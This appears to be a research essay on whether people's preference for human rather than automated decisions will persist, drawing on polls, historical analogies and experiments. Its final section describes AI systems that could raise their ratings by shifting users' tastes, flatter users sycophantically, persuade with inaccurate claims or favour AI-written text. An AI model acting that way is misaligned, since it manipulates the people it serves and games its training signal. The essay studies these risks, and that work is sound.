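People who dislike AI have good reason to avoid it, so this table doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. Even among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points in a year, from 62% to 44%, and hope fell by 11. Their anxiety and anger did not change significantly. Some of the daily users in 2026 may be new and less keen than the earlier ones, so the figures don't prove that individuals became less enthusiastic. They do show that daily users as a group can lose enthusiasm quickly, as the Americans in the six-wave panel lost some of their willingness to hand tasks to AI.

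The respondents have also become more doubtful about what AI does for them. The share who agreed that it helps them finish work faster fell by 10 points to 56%. Eight in ten thought tools designed to speed up tasks would probably make learning harder in future. Among those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier, and 15% said the reverse.

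Gallup also asked the young workers which of three kinds of work they would trust more. Most (69%) chose work that someone had done without AI, 28% chose work done with its help, and almost nobody chose work done by AI alone. This question comes closer to measuring a preference for human control than questions about anger or excitement do, but it still mixes that preference with beliefs about quality, since the workers may expect fewer errors from a colleague who works without AI.

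Anger at AI is an even poorer guide to who people want in charge. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that the oldest members of the group are the angriest, and suggested that AI may be hurting the job prospects of entry-level workers. Someone who can't find a first job and blames AI can be angry at it and still be happy to let software decide her parking appeal.

### Concern among all ages

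Gallup's survey covers only the young, so it can't show whether they differ from anyone else. Pew has asked American adults of all ages since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these shares for "more concerned than excited":

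| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2021, 31% of the youngest adults were concerned about AI, compared with 43% of the oldest. Over the next five years, the share of all adults who were concerned rose by 15 points. If each cohort had kept its views, the share would have fallen by about 1.2 points, assuming that young adults replaced the oldest at a rate of 2% of the adult population a year.

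Generational replacement can't explain that rise, since it could account for at most 10 points over five years. Pew's figures also allow a rough check on one cohort. People aged 18 to 29 in 2021 were 23 to 34 in 2026, when concern in the two age groups they fell into was 55% and 51%. So concern within this cohort probably rose from about 31% to more than half in those five years.

Most of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, at every age. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so this may well be a period effect. After 2023, concern kept rising among people under 30 but fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, which could mean that the older group was getting used to AI or had learned that it was less bad than they feared. Concern did not fall similarly among people over 65, and was still at 59%.

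Worry about jobs may explain part of young people's alarm about AI. In 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. Among people over 65, the figure rose from 58% to 63%. The worry among young people could be an age effect, which comes from being at the start of a career and could fade as they become established, or a cohort effect, which would stay with those who looked for their first job in the mid-2020s. Telling the two apart would require later surveys of the same people and an assumption about how the times had changed.

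Young people are also more negative about the longer term. They are the most likely age group to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026). Older people are more often unsure, according to *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (Pew Research Center, 2026), so part of the gap may be because fewer older people have made up their minds.

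#### Europe

The trend in Germany has gone the other way. The Weizenbaum Institute (2026) found that the share of people in Germany with a positive view of AI rose from 27% in 2023 to 37% in 2025. The rise was especially strong in groups that had been more sceptical. Cohort replacement could explain at most 4 points of the 10-point rise over those two years, so Germans must also have changed their minds.

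The German and American questions differ, and someone can view AI positively while feeling more concerned than excited about its spread. Still, people in both countries encountered much the same chatbots in the same years. If growing familiarity had the same strong effect on attitudes everywhere, the two trends should look more alike. Local events, such as the state of the job market or the tone of the news, probably matter as well. But people outside the United States also worry about work. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about AI's effect on both jobs and inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

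An older European series shows that a technology can become less popular as it spreads. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, 70% of people had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. In 2017, when the question covered AI as well as robots, the figure was 61%. A Eurobarometer published in 2025 found a little over 60% in favour of robots and AI at work, but that question was narrower, so the result does not show whether the decline has stopped.

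### Who the young want to make decisions

All these feelings are only a proxy for the control preference. A better question is who, or what, should do a particular job.

Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. For each of eight tasks, people could accept AI working alone, accept it with a final human check, or reject it. For translating between patients and staff, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% wanted a human check and 12% wanted no AI. For deciding insurance claims, only 5% would let AI work alone and 46% wanted no AI. People with more education and higher incomes were more open to AI on all eight tasks.

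Adults under 30 used to be more optimistic than those over 65 about AI's effect on patients' health, but are now less so. In 2022, 29% of adults under 30 expected AI to make patients' health worse, and a larger share expected it to make it better. By 2026, 45% expected worse health and 31% better. Over the same period, the share of people over 65 expecting better health rose by 8 points to 42%, while 26% expected worse. Opinion across the country hardly changed because these shifts partly cancelled out.

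These answers are beliefs about how well AI will work, not measures of the control premium. The same caution applies to a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, reported in HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026). The share of Americans open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, but the share who thought AI could make health care more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. Lower expectations may therefore account for much of the drop in willingness.

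Age seems to matter little when pollsters ask directly about AI taking over from people. A CBS News poll analysis of what AI, rather than people, should do found only slight differences by age. Americans were fairly comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it diagnosing them, doing their taxes or driving their taxi. The Walton Family Foundation reports that fewer than 20% of the 14- to 29-year-olds Gallup surveyed would choose AI over a human for tutoring, financial advice or customer service. Most people of that age say they want a human tutor, even though they use AI heavily for schoolwork.

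That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that young people no longer care who does the job. But the question doesn't mention a price, so it can't show how much extra they would pay for a human. To find out, and to see whether the answer changes between generations, researchers would need to vary the price or the quality and offer the same choice to 20-year-olds every few years. Those figures are needed to estimate the effect of generational replacement, which depends on the difference between the people entering the adult population and the people leaving it. General concern about AI is a poor substitute. If it were used anyway, the 2026 figures of 55% for the youngest adults and 59% for the oldest would imply a fall of 0.08 percentage points a year, or 2 points in 25 years.

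Country can make a much larger difference. *Who lets AI take over* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average, 45% agreed they would let an AI doctor diagnose them, but the share ranged from 26% to 71% across countries. Half would let an AI teach their child, and 76% would use an AI companion for help with day-to-day tasks. The most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 points after the analysis allowed for gender, mood, optimism and trust in online information. The study did not include age among its predictors, so it can't show whether young people differ in the same way everywhere.

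Trust in online information was the strongest individual predictor. The predicted share willing to accept an AI doctor was 30% among people with fairly low trust and 55% among those with fairly high trust. A generation that learns to distrust what it reads online might therefore become less willing to delegate to AI than its parents, even if it spends more of its life with computers. The survey can't establish this, because people were questioned only once and a general readiness to trust might explain both answers.

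### Nobody has yet grown up with chatbots

The youngest people in Gallup's survey were 10 or 11 when ChatGPT appeared, and the oldest were in their mid-twenties, so none of them spent their early childhood with an AI that could hold a conversation. A child born in the month of ChatGPT's release will turn 18 in November 2040, and surveys of adults can't include people who have known such systems all their lives until about then.

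In Gallup's survey, 56% of those still at school used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of the young adults. The younger respondents were also much less inclined than the older ones to think it very likely that AI would make learning harder. This could be the start of a cohort that minds AI less. It could equally be an age effect, since a 15-year-old has not yet had to compete with software for a job and may think differently at 22. No single survey can show which explanation is right.

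Parents and schools also influence how children use AI. Pupils whose parents use AI often are much more likely to use it daily or weekly themselves. About 59% of pupils had talked to their parents about AI, and 79% of those conversations touched on the risk of relying on it too much. The share of pupils who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74% in a year. Among pupils whose school had a policy, the share who could use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. Children are therefore learning both to use AI and to be wary of it, often from the same adults.

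## How living under an arrangement changes what people want

Pupils don't choose their school's rules on AI, and adults also live under many arrangements they didn't choose. Courts, welfare offices and banks settle who will make a decision before any particular person needs one. If people come to want the arrangement they live under, a switch to automated decisions would create some of its own supporters. The best evidence that years under an arrangement can make people want it comes from German reunification, the spread of democracy and a road charge in Stockholm, none of which involved machines.

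### East and West Germans after reunification

Germany was divided from 1945 to 1990 along a border that depended on where the Allied armies stood and what their governments negotiated, not on what Germans wanted. The division therefore came close to randomly assigning people to two systems. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used it to test whether communism had changed what people wanted from the state (*Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, working paper 2006, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007).

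The economists used a large household survey in which Germans said, in 1997 and 2002, who should be responsible for people's financial security in five areas: unemployment, illness, old age, long-term care and families. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". They compared people who had lived in the East before reunification with those who had lived in the West, and adjusted for age, education, income, occupation and family.

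Easterners were more likely to want the state to take all or most of the responsibility. A later re-analysis puts the gap in 1997 at 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on the area. The gap was especially wide among older people, who had spent longer under communism, as we would expect if the system had caused it.

By 2002 the gap had narrowed. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept closing at the same pace. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to cohort replacement and the rest to people changing their minds.

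Convergence now looks slower than that forecast. When the survey repeated the question in 2017, only the gap on unemployment had narrowed much further. The gap on illness had narrowed by just 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points, and at that rate would take another 98 years to close. On average, individual easterners and westerners stopped converging after 2002, and most of the later narrowing came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. Even among people born after reunification, those whose parents had lived in the East were more likely to favour the state.

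Only part of this gap reflects a change in taste. The East was poorer and received more public money, which gave its people a practical reason to want a generous state. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (NBER, 2006) attributes about a third of the difference to this. Easterners were also more likely to believe that social conditions, not individual effort, determine how a person's life turns out, which is a difference in belief rather than taste.

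Migration is a more serious problem. About 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, out of a population that had peaked at 19 million. If people who disliked a powerful state were the most likely to leave, the East would have favoured the state more even without communism changing anyone's views. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that individuals would then have kept their views after 1990, but many changed them. This reply applies only to the part of the gap that closed. The rest could still reflect who left, and other economists have found that the two regions already differed before the division.

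### Years spent under democracy

Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015), in *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, used 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries to compare people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Support for democracy was higher among those who had lived under it longer. About 8.5 extra years was associated with as much additional support as having a secondary rather than a primary education.

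Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, tested whether support for democracy depends on how well it works. They counted the years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six, and compared age groups within a country, across countries and over time. Ten more years of democracy raised support by about 4% of a standard deviation, or 0.8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. Finishing high school was associated with a difference of about 20% of a standard deviation, which would take about 50 years of democracy to match at this rate. The two papers compare different levels of education, but the effect in this one is clearly much smaller.

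The researchers then separated successful years of democracy from unsuccessful ones, measuring success by economic growth, corruption, armed conflict and public spending. Ten more years of successful democracy raised support by 4% to 8% of a standard deviation, depending on the measure. Years of unsuccessful democracy had no significant effect on overall support. On this evidence, people come to support an arrangement when it works for them, and familiarity alone is not enough.

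One survey question, close to the subject of automated decisions, asked whether it would be good for experts, not the government, to decide what is best for the country. People with longer experience of democracy were more likely to reject the idea. When the researchers measured success by growth, again only the successful years made a clear difference. This suggests that people who have seen elected governments do well are less willing to hand their decisions to someone they can't vote out.

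Countries don't become democratic at random, so a wider social change might have produced both the democracy and the support for it. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this and found that democracy in the ten years before a person's birth had no effect on her support, and that experience of democracy didn't change people's views on unrelated matters such as family life. Immigrants in Europe also tended to support democracy more the longer their countries of birth had been democratic, although those estimates were less precise. These results make a wider social change a less likely cause, but they don't rule it out.

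The effect was about as large in middle age as in youth, which fits poorly with the idea that people form their political views early and keep them. Successful democracy also improved people's opinion of how democracies run an economy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore think that people learn from experience what democracy can achieve. If they are right, much of the effect comes from people updating their beliefs about democracy.

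It is less clear whether people also get used to being ruled without a say. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, a summary of the 2015 study, reports that the habituation effect applies to dictatorships too. Acemoglu and colleagues found no such effect, even for dictatorships that performed well. East Germany seems to support the first view, since its people still wanted the state to provide for them even though its economy had fallen far behind the West's. But they may have wanted back only the part of the system that had worked for them. They did not reject democracy, and *How to explain the German East–West divide* cites research showing that easterners now consider it as legitimate as westerners do, although they are less satisfied with how it works.

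### The road charge that Stockholm came to accept

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city at busy times. The city's mayor had promised not to do this, but the Green Party made a trial the price of its support for the national government. The trial ended before a referendum that September, in which 53% voted to keep the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote:

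| Year | Stage | In favour, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Debate before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | A few months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | A few months after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent charge | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent charge | 68% |

Support doubled between 2005 and 2011, a rise of 34 points. The surveys covered slightly different areas, but that accounts for only about 3 of those points. Another 9 only made up for the fall during the dispute before the trial.

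The fall in support resembles reactance to a plan that might still be stopped, except that it was largest among people who did not expect to pay. In the experiments by Laurin and colleagues, only people who stood to lose a freedom reacted. Eliasson suggests that hostile talk about motorists and the mayor's broken promise turned people against the charge even if it cost them nothing.

Support rose later even though people's beliefs about the charge's benefits hardly changed. By 2010 and 2011 those beliefs were back to about their 2004 level, while support stayed high. This counts against the usual explanation, that people came to support the charge because they saw it work. Traffic into and out of the inner city did fall by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. But support also grew among people whose beliefs about the benefits were the same. Among those who thought the benefits were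 large, it rose from a low of 63% to 90%, and among those who saw no effect it more than tripled. Even among drivers who often paid, it rose from 15% to 53%.

*The Stockholm congestion charges*, an assessment five years after the charges began, gives more weight to their real and perceived effects on traffic and to people's environmental and political attitudes. The two accounts are partly compatible. At any one time, people who believe in the benefits are much more likely to support the charges, but this does not explain why support rose in every group.

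In *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, Hess and Börjesson (2019) compared four cities and found that much the same attitudes explained people's answers in each. They concluded that support rises mainly because people tend to favour whatever arrangement is in place. Hamrak and Simonovits measured a similar attachment to existing drug laws, but in Stockholm the attachment moved to a new arrangement. It also lasted for years, while Laurin's studies of new laws followed people for only about a week. Still, Hess and Börjesson reached their conclusion largely by ruling out other causes, and Eliasson suggests several more, including the referendum, which gave the charge democratic approval, and a later agreement to spend the revenue on a new road.

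Many people didn't notice that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more positive that year. In 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive in 2006. Surveys that ask people whether they have grown more comfortable with AI may therefore miss much of the change.

Living under a congestion charge does not always increase support for it. Gothenburg introduced a charge similar to Stockholm's in 2013, and voters there rejected it in a consultative referendum. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, which compares the two cities over a longer period, found that support was rising in Stockholm and declining in Gothenburg. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* adds that support fell slightly after the cities revised their systems.

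### How automated decisions could win or lose support

An automated system that works well could gain support in the same ways. Suppose a welfare office lets software decide claims, and payments that used to take six weeks arrive in two days. Claimants would learn that the software is fast, as citizens learn what a democracy can deliver. They might also come to favour the software simply because it is already in place, and only this second change could lower the control premium.

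These changes might happen at very different speeds. In Stockholm, support for the road charge rose by 19 points in about a year, whereas decades of living under democracy raise support for it only a little. Eliasson argues that views of the road charge were unstable because few people had thought much about it before. Opinions about software that handles parking appeals are probably just as unstable, and could shift within months of its introduction. Convictions about who may send a person to prison would probably change more slowly, if at all.

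Whether a system seems successful depends on who is judging. If the welfare software wrongly rejects 1 claim in 100, 99 claimants see it work and the other may lose her rent money. Unless her case becomes public, support could grow among the majority while the system keeps harming people like her.

When failures become public, support can collapse quickly. In August 2020, after exams in England were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm helped set school-leavers' grades and lowered many that teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and the government went back to the teachers' grades within days. The research on democracy would not predict such a collapse, since it found that bad years failed to build support but did not significantly reduce it. Support for an automated system may be more fragile because people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's and can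 still remember the human alternative.

### Legal rights to a human decision

The law can also keep humans involved. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In these two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

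Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. But it doesn't entitle an applicant to have a human decide her case.

The GDPR and the AI Act are both under revision. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package of amendments to both laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to cut costs for businesses. The member states agreed their position on the data protection rules on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the changes to the GDPR were not yet law. Article 14 of the AI Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August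 2026, but the Commission's package proposed a delay.

Such rights could help preserve the preference for human control by keeping a human available, so that people can go on comparing human decisions with automated ones. People may also become attached to the right itself and resist losing it, as Stockholm's residents came to accept the congestion charge once it was in place.

A right to human review gives people little experience of human decisions if few of them use it. Suppose a bank's software rejects 1,000 loan applications, 20 applicants ask for a human review, and the reviewer changes one decision. Then 980 applicants have no contact with a human, and 19 of the other 20 learn that asking made no difference. If people support what works for them, a slow or perfunctory review could weaken their wish to have a human involved.

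A right to appeal to a person might also make a bank's customers more willing to accept automated decisions, even if their control premium stays the same. Baseball players who opposed replacing the umpire welcomed a system that let them appeal calls, although those appeals went from a human to a machine.

The German and democracy studies are only indirect evidence on this, because they concern whole political systems rather than a right that a person may never use. East Germans' preferences outlasted their state by decades, which suggests that a wish for human decisions could also last long without a law to protect it.

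A more direct test would compare countries whose laws differ. The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in 2025 it passed a law that allows fully automated decisions in more cases, provided people can still obtain human intervention. If researchers measured the control premium in Britain and in similar EU countries over the next decade, a faster fall in Britain would be some evidence that the stricter rule helps sustain the preference. The comparison would be much less useful if the EU relaxed its own rule in the meantime.

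## How AI systems could change what people want and regard as normal

AI could change people's preference for human control through conversation and writing, as well as by becoming familiar. Passengers could get used to a push-button lift, but it couldn't tell them that they no longer needed an operator. A patient can discuss with a chatbot whether a doctor or an AI should read her X-ray, and an AI may have written the article that made her ask. A company that sells automation might use AI to change this preference on purpose, but the change could also happen without anyone intending it.

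Experiments have clearly shown that conversations with AI change people's opinions. There is much less evidence that they change how much people want a human to decide, and some of the ways this could happen are supported only by argument.

### Training that rewards a change of taste

Developers commonly train AI on signs that users are satisfied, such as ratings, clicks or time spent. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that these methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. If a system can influence what users want, it can raise its score either by serving them better or by making them easier to please.

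Suppose an assistant manages Maria's household budget, and she rates it from 0 to 10 each month. It can either leave the decisions to her or make them itself. At first she wants to decide, so she gives it 6 if it asks her and 3 if it decides for her. After a month of it deciding for her, she likes the arrangement and gives it 10 for the same behaviour.

| What the assistant does | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total | Total by Maria's original taste |
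|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks her both times | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Decides both times | 3 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

Training that maximises the total rating favours an assistant that decides for her, even though that option is much worse by her original taste. Nobody has to program the assistant to change her, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scored best. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and gains 100 points each time after that, so influencing him produces a net gain over any period longer than two steps.

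The obvious fixes have their own problems. If training looked only one month ahead, asking Maria would win by 6 to 3, but Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. If training instead judged everything by her original taste, the assistant would keep asking her, but it would also ignore any good reason she later had for changing her mind. A therapy chatbot built on this principle might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts because its user endorsed them at the start. The researchers compared eight ways of choosing which of a person's preferences should count, and each one either led to unwanted influence or made the system so cautious that doing nothing was often its best option.

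This result shows that an AI system can have an incentive to change a user's taste for control, not that any system has done so. The incentive also depends on users coming to like having decisions made for them, as Maria did. If she had found the second month as irritating as the first, the assistant would have scored 6 points by deciding for her and more by asking.

### Changing minds in conversation

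An AI can influence people's opinions without arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, while opinion was evenly balanced among those who wrote without an opinionated assistant. The assistant seems to have added to people's own thinking rather than replacing it.

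In later experiments, researchers instructed chatbots to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with a chatbot running one of 19 language models. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised the average shift in opinion from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

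By 2026, AI was more persuasive than the best human debaters in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and could choose the issues. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human's length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

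Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect. Nobody knows whether the effects of many conversations would add up, but Hackenburg and colleagues expect the real-world consequences to depend on how often people talk to AI.

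If AI persuades mainly by supplying claims, it may change beliefs more than tastes. Suppose a patient's doctor misreads 10 X-rays in 100, and she will switch to an AI only if it is more than 4 percentage points better. The clinic's AI misreads 8 in 100, but a chatbot convinces her that it misreads only 3, so she switches because she expects it to be 7 points better. The chatbot has misled her about the AI's accuracy, but she still requires the same margin and will go back to the doctor if she learns the true figure.

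An experiment on moral judgements comes closer to showing that chatbots can change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed four of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements moved in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the shift was even larger two weeks later. Their judgements of scenarios they discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally convincing.

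This result matters because the belief that only a person may sentence another person is also a moral judgement. But the sample was very small, and the effect grew over two weeks, whereas the effects in the much larger political experiments faded. The conversations also did not change participants' views on punishment.

Firm convictions may be harder to shift. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Those with moderate views seemed easiest to convince, while some with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers inferred this from reading the conversations and present it as a prediction for others to test. If it holds, a chatbot that praises automated courts could win over people who had hardly thought about the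 subject and make those who already objected more opposed.

### Coming to depend on an AI

People also return to AI because they like how it treats them. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues have studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI to flatter users and agree with them. According to *Tailored to you*, they found that several language models gave more sycophantic advice than humans did, and that this advice weakened people's intention to act considerately in conflicts with others. The team also found that people trusted a flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

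People may use AI more often without becoming less keen to make their own decisions. An AI that flatters a user by telling her that her decision was right leaves her in charge, and perhaps too sure of herself. Flattery could raise her opinion of AI, which would lead her to delegate more, while also raising her opinion of her own judgement, which would lead her to delegate less.

For a month, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user. Stronger encouragement had some effect on how attached people became. They also varied whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. According to *Tailored to you*, memory made people see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool, but didn't make it more enjoyable or affect people's social and emotional health.

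*Tailored to you* measured what people regard as normal. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice on their relationships. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people in general to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Acceptance of telling a chatbot intimate things rose most, by 0.74 points, and acceptance of asking one for advice rose least, by 0.17 points.

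In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. In the third, the chatbot had a profile of each user from a questionnaire, and people's comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that a chatbot using a profile seems more like a machine, and so a less obvious substitute for a person. Since all three groups used AI, the experiment can't show how the answers would have changed without it. But the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups suggests that a chatbot's design affects whether it displaces human advisers.

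People who use the same chatbot can change their views in opposite directions. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked to a chatbot called Day for a month. Five came to agree that an AI could be a friend, while two who had already disagreed came to disagree strongly.

#### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show how AI can affect volunteers, but not how often similar effects occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher needed to read them.

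The classification covered three risks: that the AI leads users to false beliefs, that users hand over their moral judgements, and that they hand over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values. The team called this *disempowerment potential* because it is seldom clear from a conversation what the user values. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this is loose agreement because there were only four levels.

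Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the conversations the classifier flagged, users typically asked for a verdict on a partner or for the exact words of a message, and seldom objected to the response. Some later regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them.

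Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed can't explain the whole increase.

The rise may not mean that people became more willing to hand things over. The team notes that different kinds of users may be leaving ratings, and that better models make fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about. Suppose that of every 100 rated conversations, 5 are worrying and another 50 are complaints about simple errors. If those complaints halve, 75 rated conversations remain, and the share of worrying ones rises from 5% to 6.7% although their number hasn't changed.

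Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. But when such a conversation showed signs of regret over a decision or moral judgement, users rated it worse than average. Carroll and colleagues worry about this pattern because a developer who trained on raw ratings would reward the AI for behaviour that could disempower users.

It is less clear whether developers' training has this effect. Sharma's team tested a *preference model*, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented requests. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that took over from the user. That is mildly reassuring about one company's training, but the program scored single answers, so it could not have detected a strategy like the budget assistant's, which works only after the user has changed.

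The conversations don't show where the wish to hand over decisions came from. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband may have asked her sister the same thing for years. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and they don't count deference by itself as disempowerment.

### Advice in which AI is one of the options

People increasingly ask chatbots what to study or where to invest, and the answers tend to favour AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) put 100 such questions to 11 models and asked for five recommendations each time. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually first. That alone doesn't prove a bias, since AI may be a sensible suggestion for someone starting a company in 2026.

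The salary test is more convincing. The researchers gave the models descriptions of real jobs and changed only the title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one. This raised the predicted salary by about 10%, whereas real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than closely matched non-AI jobs. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for other jobs.

An inflated salary might lead a student to choose a course in machine learning, but it gives her no reason to prefer an AI doctor to a human one. Advice on whether to trust an AI or a human expert would be more relevant to the control premium. Trabelsi and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues (2026) suggesting that language models may favor algorithms over human experts. This bias would weaken the public's preference for human control only if it appeared in the models' advice, users followed that advice, and the effect on their attitudes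 lasted.

Language models also favour text written by language models. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between products and between research papers based on descriptions written by humans or by AI. The models generally chose the AI's version more often than human judges did, which was the paper's criterion for bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. The models seem to favour AI-written text in general, which makes the bias harder to avoid by using one company's model to check another's.

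If AI agents shop for people, this bias gives sellers a reason to have AI write their descriptions. Customers would then see less human writing, whatever they prefer. At first this changes only what is available, but people who rarely see human work may come to regard AI's work as normal.

### Which ideas spread

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument about culture, by which they mean beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media. They treat ideas as competing to spread, somewhat as living things compete to reproduce. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it. Ideas that helped the people who held them, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes, tended to spread. Harmful ideas spread too, but one that badly damaged a community tended to disappear along with it.

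Once AI can write, pass on and select cultural products, ideas will depend less on people to spread. An idea may spread because AI systems process it easily or because it benefits them. Cultural change could also speed up, leaving people less time to learn to resist harmful ideas, the way they slowly learned to recognise spam. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect human culture to vanish at once. People might produce more art than ever while having less influence over the overall direction of culture.

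Their example of an idea that AI helps to spread is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts ended up in later models' training data. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of instruction.

Even a slight bias in AI systems can matter if it recurs. Suppose half the articles about automated courts defend human judges, half defend software, and readers like both equally. If AI editors pass on the pro-software articles 10% more often than the others in each round of rewriting and sharing, pro-software articles will outnumber the others by about 2.6 to 1 (1.1¹⁰) after ten rounds. Without any change in readers' views, only 28% of the articles in circulation would then defend human judges.

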